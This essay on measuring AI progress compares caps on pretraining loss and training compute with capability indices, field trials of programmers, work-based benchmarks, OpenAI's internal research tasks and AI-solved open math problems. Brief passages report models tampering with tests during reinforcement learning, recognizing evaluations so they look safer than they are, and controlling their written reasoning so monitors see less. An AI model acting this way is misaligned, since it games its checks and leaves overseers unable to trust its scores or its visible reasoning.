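Even one company's series is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible loss. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as which of two equally good names a programmer picked. If the minimum loss for OpenAI's code is 0.6, then going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes a fifth. Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit scores in a similar way, but experts can recheck the key, while nobody can look up how predictable a codebase is. A limit at a fixed loss avoids this problem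 as long as nobody claims to know how far it is from the minimum.

### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan's main objection is that some of the largest recent gains left loss almost unchanged. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Most of the benchmarks in that version are internal, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers.

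| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

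The gains came mostly from *reinforcement learning*. The developer gives a model a problem, lets it write many attempts, checks them with software, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to break a task into steps, notice errors and try again. Companies measure pretraining loss before this training, so it can't reflect the gains. The nearly equal losses suggest that OpenAI built GPT-4o and o1 on the same pretrained model or very similar ones.

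Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not solve the problem. The model must give a probability for the next token immediately, without working anything out in writing first, so the test would not measure skills that depend on working through a problem in writing.

A model can lead on one measure and trail on the other, as GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI pretrained it on a very large scale, but its release disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But Anthropic's index puts GPT-4.5 four points ahead of that model, so even the index score depends on which abilities count.

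Kaplan's table offers some support for using loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the two models in it that don't reason at length before answering, and the one with the lower loss scores higher. Loss may therefore predict ability well among models with similar post-training. The index may also exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds if, like Epoch's measures, it mostly covers programming and mathematics, where such training works best. A broad gain in knowledge or writing would then count for less. But such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, since o3 solved hard problems that GPT-4o could not.

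Pachocki could also reply that reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining, so loss determines how capable the model can eventually become. The table doesn't rule this out, but among models with a loss of about 0.9, each scored much higher than the one before, with no sign of a ceiling. Kaplan accepts a weaker version, that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities, not an upper one.

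### What a cap on loss would do

If developers had agreed in 2024 to stop at a loss of 0.89, the cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A cap of 138 on Anthropic's index would have blocked o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but allowed GPT-4.5.

A cap would also limit pretraining and so give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees greater risks. If software rewards an attempt that only appears to succeed, for instance because the model altered the test, training makes that behavior more likely. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) says that Anthropic uses several thousand training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time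 to find better training methods. They might then advance faster once the limit was lifted.

IT之家 also gives evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. If the trend is real, a cap on pretraining would keep companies from building models that are both larger and safer. But these scores can't settle the dispute, because the four models may differ in more than size, and Kaplan warns that models have become better at recognizing tests. A model that recognizes a test might score well without being safer, a problem Pachocki expects to get worse as loss falls.

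Companies could also get around a cap on loss easily. Developers usually game a measure by making a model look better than it is, for example by training on test questions, but under a cap they would want the pretrained model to look worse. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan pointed out that changes in training could raise the loss without weakening the model. For example, a company might leave data resembling the test text out of pretraining and add it afterwards. Auditors would have to judge whether a pretrained model was as good as the company could make it, which is much harder than running a test.

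According to Faisal, Kaplan instead wants to track ability after all training is complete, using a measure such as the Epoch index, along with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. He links this to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a set period before using their strongest new models to develop the next ones.

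These measures cover more of what matters, but they can also be gamed. A company that wanted to stay below a cap on an index could test its model with a poor harness or at a low reasoning setting, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that such choices can move a score by dozens of points. A developer can also watch the loss during pretraining and stop a run before it crosses a limit, whereas an index score comes only after post-training and testing, when the company already has the model.

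There is also a good safety argument for measuring loss. The monitors that Pachocki wants to replace read the reasoning a model writes down. A model that predicts the next token very well has done a lot of work without writing anything, so a lower loss may mean that more of its thinking is hidden from the monitors. The test doesn't let a model reason in writing, which is a flaw in a general measure of ability but may be an advantage here. Kaplan agrees that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally. IT之家 reports that he also says Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks separate monitoring models can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if companies make the monitors stronger as the models grow.

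Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than suggested by Faisal's headline, which has Kaplan saying that OpenAI's speed limit won't work. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan supports sharing loss data and calls loss an excellent research tool. They disagree mainly about how much weight loss should carry in a limit. Kaplan's table is a strong reason not to use loss alone, but it doesn't rule out using loss as an early warning, so that a pretrained model with loss below some level would automatically get closer testing during and after reinforcement learning.

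### Limits on computing power

Governments have already used another fixed measure, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 to decide which developers it covers.

Training compute has a true zero, doesn't depend on a test text or a tokenizer, and is available before training begins. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why it suited regulators. Large training runs needed scarce chips and energy that governments could track, and the scaling laws let governments predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be, so they could prepare for it before it was built.

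The prediction became less reliable as companies put more of their effort into post-training and more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that the more capable GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. It also notes that the total is hard to define. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the computing power used to write it should count toward the smaller model's training.

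Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he thinks a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some strong models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He says much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow. He still considers computing power essential.

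The best argument for preferring loss to computing power is that a more efficient pretraining method lets a company reach a lower loss with the same number of operations, so a limit on loss would cover models that a limit on operations would miss. Neither limit accounts for better reinforcement learning unless the operations used in that stage also count, and even then it would miss gains from a more efficient method.

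Regulators can keep a threshold on computing power useful by lowering it. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he thinks its training is more efficient, and he considers that reasonable. But regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Epoch estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, so a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress.

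## Work outside benchmarks: field trials, delivered projects and open problems

A developer can report prediction error, training compute and benchmark scores before anyone has used the model for real work. Results from that work could provide an independent check, because employers, clients and mathematicians set the tasks for their own reasons. But researchers still have to decide which tasks to count, what to compare the results with and who judges them.

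### Programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

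METR started a larger trial that August, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks that prohibited it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

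Suppose a programmer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of about 8%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and programmers, and about 20% overall under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

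Hours saved are easy to interpret, but measuring them requires a baseline of people working without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR could give every programmer the same fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks they dread doing without AI, but METR would then be choosing the tasks, as the maker of a benchmark does.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the baseline problem. In May 2026 METR (2026) surveyed people about the speed and value of their work, but warned that respondents find these hard to estimate. The programmers studied in 2025 had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. According to Infobae, informal staff polls at Anthropic in October gave speed-ups as high as 12-fold, and METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

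### Tests passed and code accepted

A coding benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. Project maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR has graded the same code by both standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average, drawn from projects in the first trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could use unchanged. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew they were reading an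 AI's code.

METR (2026) published a stronger version of the comparison in March. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. Human judgment is evidently noisy, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

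On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted their solutions on about 21%. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to a little over 30%, which leaves a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap appeared in all three projects. The tests rarely rejected good code. The maintainers reviewed rejected solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where this had happened. OpenAI found far more faulty tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified, probably because it examined only tasks that its model kept failing.

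The growth of the gap over time is much less certain than the gap itself. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. So the test scores clearly overstated how much usable code these models wrote, but they may have shown fairly accurately how fast the models were improving.

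The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a solution after the first review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Newer models might also do better.

### Finished projects

OpenAI's GDPval, from late 2025, had people judge whole pieces of work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supplied the files needed. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

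The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including product videos, architectural plans and small video games. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
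|---|---|---|
| Tasks | professionals' own work, written up as assignments | finished freelance projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | which of two unlabeled pieces of work is better? | would a client accept this in place of the freelancer's work? |
| GPT-5's score, late 2025 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

Judges in both studies apply a similar standard, that the AI must match a human professional, so the 37-point gap comes mostly from the choice of work. GDPval tasks largely involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects take about four times as long and lean towards video, sound and three-dimensional design, which require software that the agents of 2025 could barely operate. The two studies therefore give very different estimates of how much paid computer work GPT-5 could do, even though both used real jobs and human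 judges.

GDPval scores then rose quickly, to 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Judges preferred the human expert's work to GPT-5.4's in the other 17% of comparisons. Each task came with complete instructions and left out the conversations in which a professional finds out what the client wants, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of anyone's job.

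On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent at launch, Manus, scored 2.5%. That figure is more than a year old and is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but it shows that a test built from real work can be so hard that scores bunch near zero. When the evaluators compared the agents with one another, newer ones clearly did better work than older ones, though almost none of it was good enough for a client. Counting only accepted projects would have hidden that improvement.

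Both studies still limited the work they tested. GDPval covered only selected occupations and work that produces a digital file, and the Remote Labor Index left out projects that required talking to the client. Human judges are also expensive, so Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a version with an AI judge. METR suspects that benchmarks like GDPval-AA share the weakness it found in SWE-bench Verified.

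### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has an even more direct source, the tasks its researchers give to AI agents during their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the agents complete these tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages cover very uneven results. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

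OpenAI's researchers chose which of these tasks to delegate, and nobody designed the tasks as a test. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Suppose agents always succeed on 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the work, the average is 36%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and increase monitoring to two fifths, the average rises to 47%, although the agents are no better. The average can also understate improvement if researchers trust newer agents with harder work. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the success rate for each kind of task every month.

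OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These choices were hypothetical, so actual use is firmer evidence of demand. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that increased activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

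### Comparing the work with the benchmarks

OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to Epoch's own estimate of 14. At that rate, it would rise about 10 points over the seven months from March to October. On Epoch's scale, a 10-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and by 7 or 8 on ARC-AGI. The odds of success on OpenAI's research tasks rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones, so the agents' record at work improved about as much as a typical benchmark would have. This is a rough check, because OpenAI's index may use different tests and the mix of tasks may have changed, but it suggests that the index reflects something that matters outside the tests.

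Task lengths agree less well with forecasts. Naam calculates that forecasts based on capability indices and METR's time horizons overstate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. He adds that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts predict.

The estimated rate of progress depends on the success rate required. If we treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can fit a METR-style curve to each month's pair of results. The task length at which agents succeed half the time then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The length for 80% success barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used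 to fit it, but the October figure matches the 16 minutes that Naam gets by another method. These figures suggest that agents' reliability on short tasks improved much more slowly than their ability to do long ones.

Even at 50% success, 133 minutes is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a leading model in May. Some of that gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Researchers also make vague requests and use faulty tools, problems that benchmark designers try to remove.

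### Open mathematical problems

An open mathematical problem has no known answer that could leak into a model's training data. It does not get easier with age, and whether a proof is correct does not depend on the harness that produced it. Mathematicians chose these problems long before AI could attempt them, so they come closest to a measure that no test designer controls.

In December 2026 the LessWrong user djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. A much older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, also found a slow normal pace. It estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100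 years, which implies about 0.7 resolutions a year per 100 conjectures. The recent rate is about 90 times higher. The AI Impacts figure may be biased by which conjectures people remember, but no plausible bias is large enough to explain that difference.

Among the top 300 problems in the December count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be done by searching through many candidates.

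The share of problems solved still depends on the ranking. Ranking by mentions favors old problems that are easy to state, and each problem counts the same whether its solution changes a field or matters little beyond the problem itself. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a share for a different ranking and a different set of results. The hundreds of proofs OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 covered 90 of the top 500 problems, or 18%, in a ranking called Proof of Atlas. The article also notes that one of the main results, a faster method for multiplying matrices, has not yet proved faster in any practical case.

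The October release also had a known number of attempts, which is rare. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372, a success rate of about 9%. Mowshowitz writes that the agents mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computing per solution, so more effort would probably have solved more. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not reveal which problems its agents had failed on. Without that list, outsiders cannot identify the model's limits.

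Checking the answers is also hard. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and only 127 of the 372 solutions came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the original 722 manuscripts, all from a group without such proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems avoids this difficulty by including only problems whose solutions a program can verify. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one may be very hard, but a computer can check a candidate almost instantly. The collection also has a fixed number of problems, and by August 2026 AI had solved 3 of the 50, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI. But the verification rule also affects this result, because it excludes problems whose answer is a long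 argument.

Open problems are a poor way to rank models. Once a developer publishes its model's proof, every later model may have been trained on it. The first company to try a problem gets the credit, even if its rivals' models could have solved it the same week. A count of solved problems therefore measures what the whole field has achieved with the effort companies chose to make.

A fixed list of open problems also runs out, though new questions arise all the time. If the remaining 68 problems were no harder than the first 32, they would all be solved in about a year. A writer quoted on Willison's weblog warns that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion".

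Some mathematicians have already begun to change their behavior in response, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some no longer put open conjectures at the end of their papers, so that AI companies can't collect them, and that others publish early to avoid being beaten by AI. If the best new questions stay private, future lists will contain those that mathematicians cared less about hiding. Before the October release, 28 winners of the Fields Medal had published a letter objecting to the use of open problems as a test of AI. They argued that it could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. Peter Woit, who writes about mathematics at Columbia University, argues in *Slopocalypse* that solving problems was always a proxy for new understanding. If so, the number of solved problems has the same weakness as a benchmark,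 because AI companies can raise it without producing new understanding.

### Well-specified and messy work

OpenAI's unreleased model solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, while its agents failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. METR's distinction between well-specified and messy tasks explains this better than human difficulty does, since serving code is routine work for an experienced engineer. A mathematical problem states exactly what would count as a solution, whereas code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit with other systems and meet requirements that nobody wrote down.

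Automatic rewards in training probably widen the difference between well-specified work and work that requires judgment, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers only the well-specified work. One of the judgment tests that METR added in November required models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labor. Those working on post-training and safety monitoring said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that the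 division of labor is already changing in at least one area.

METR raised the possibility in 2025 that the gap might close quickly if AI models could grade messy work reliably, because companies could then train models on it much as they do on mathematics. Its November tests provided a small piece of relevant evidence, as models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
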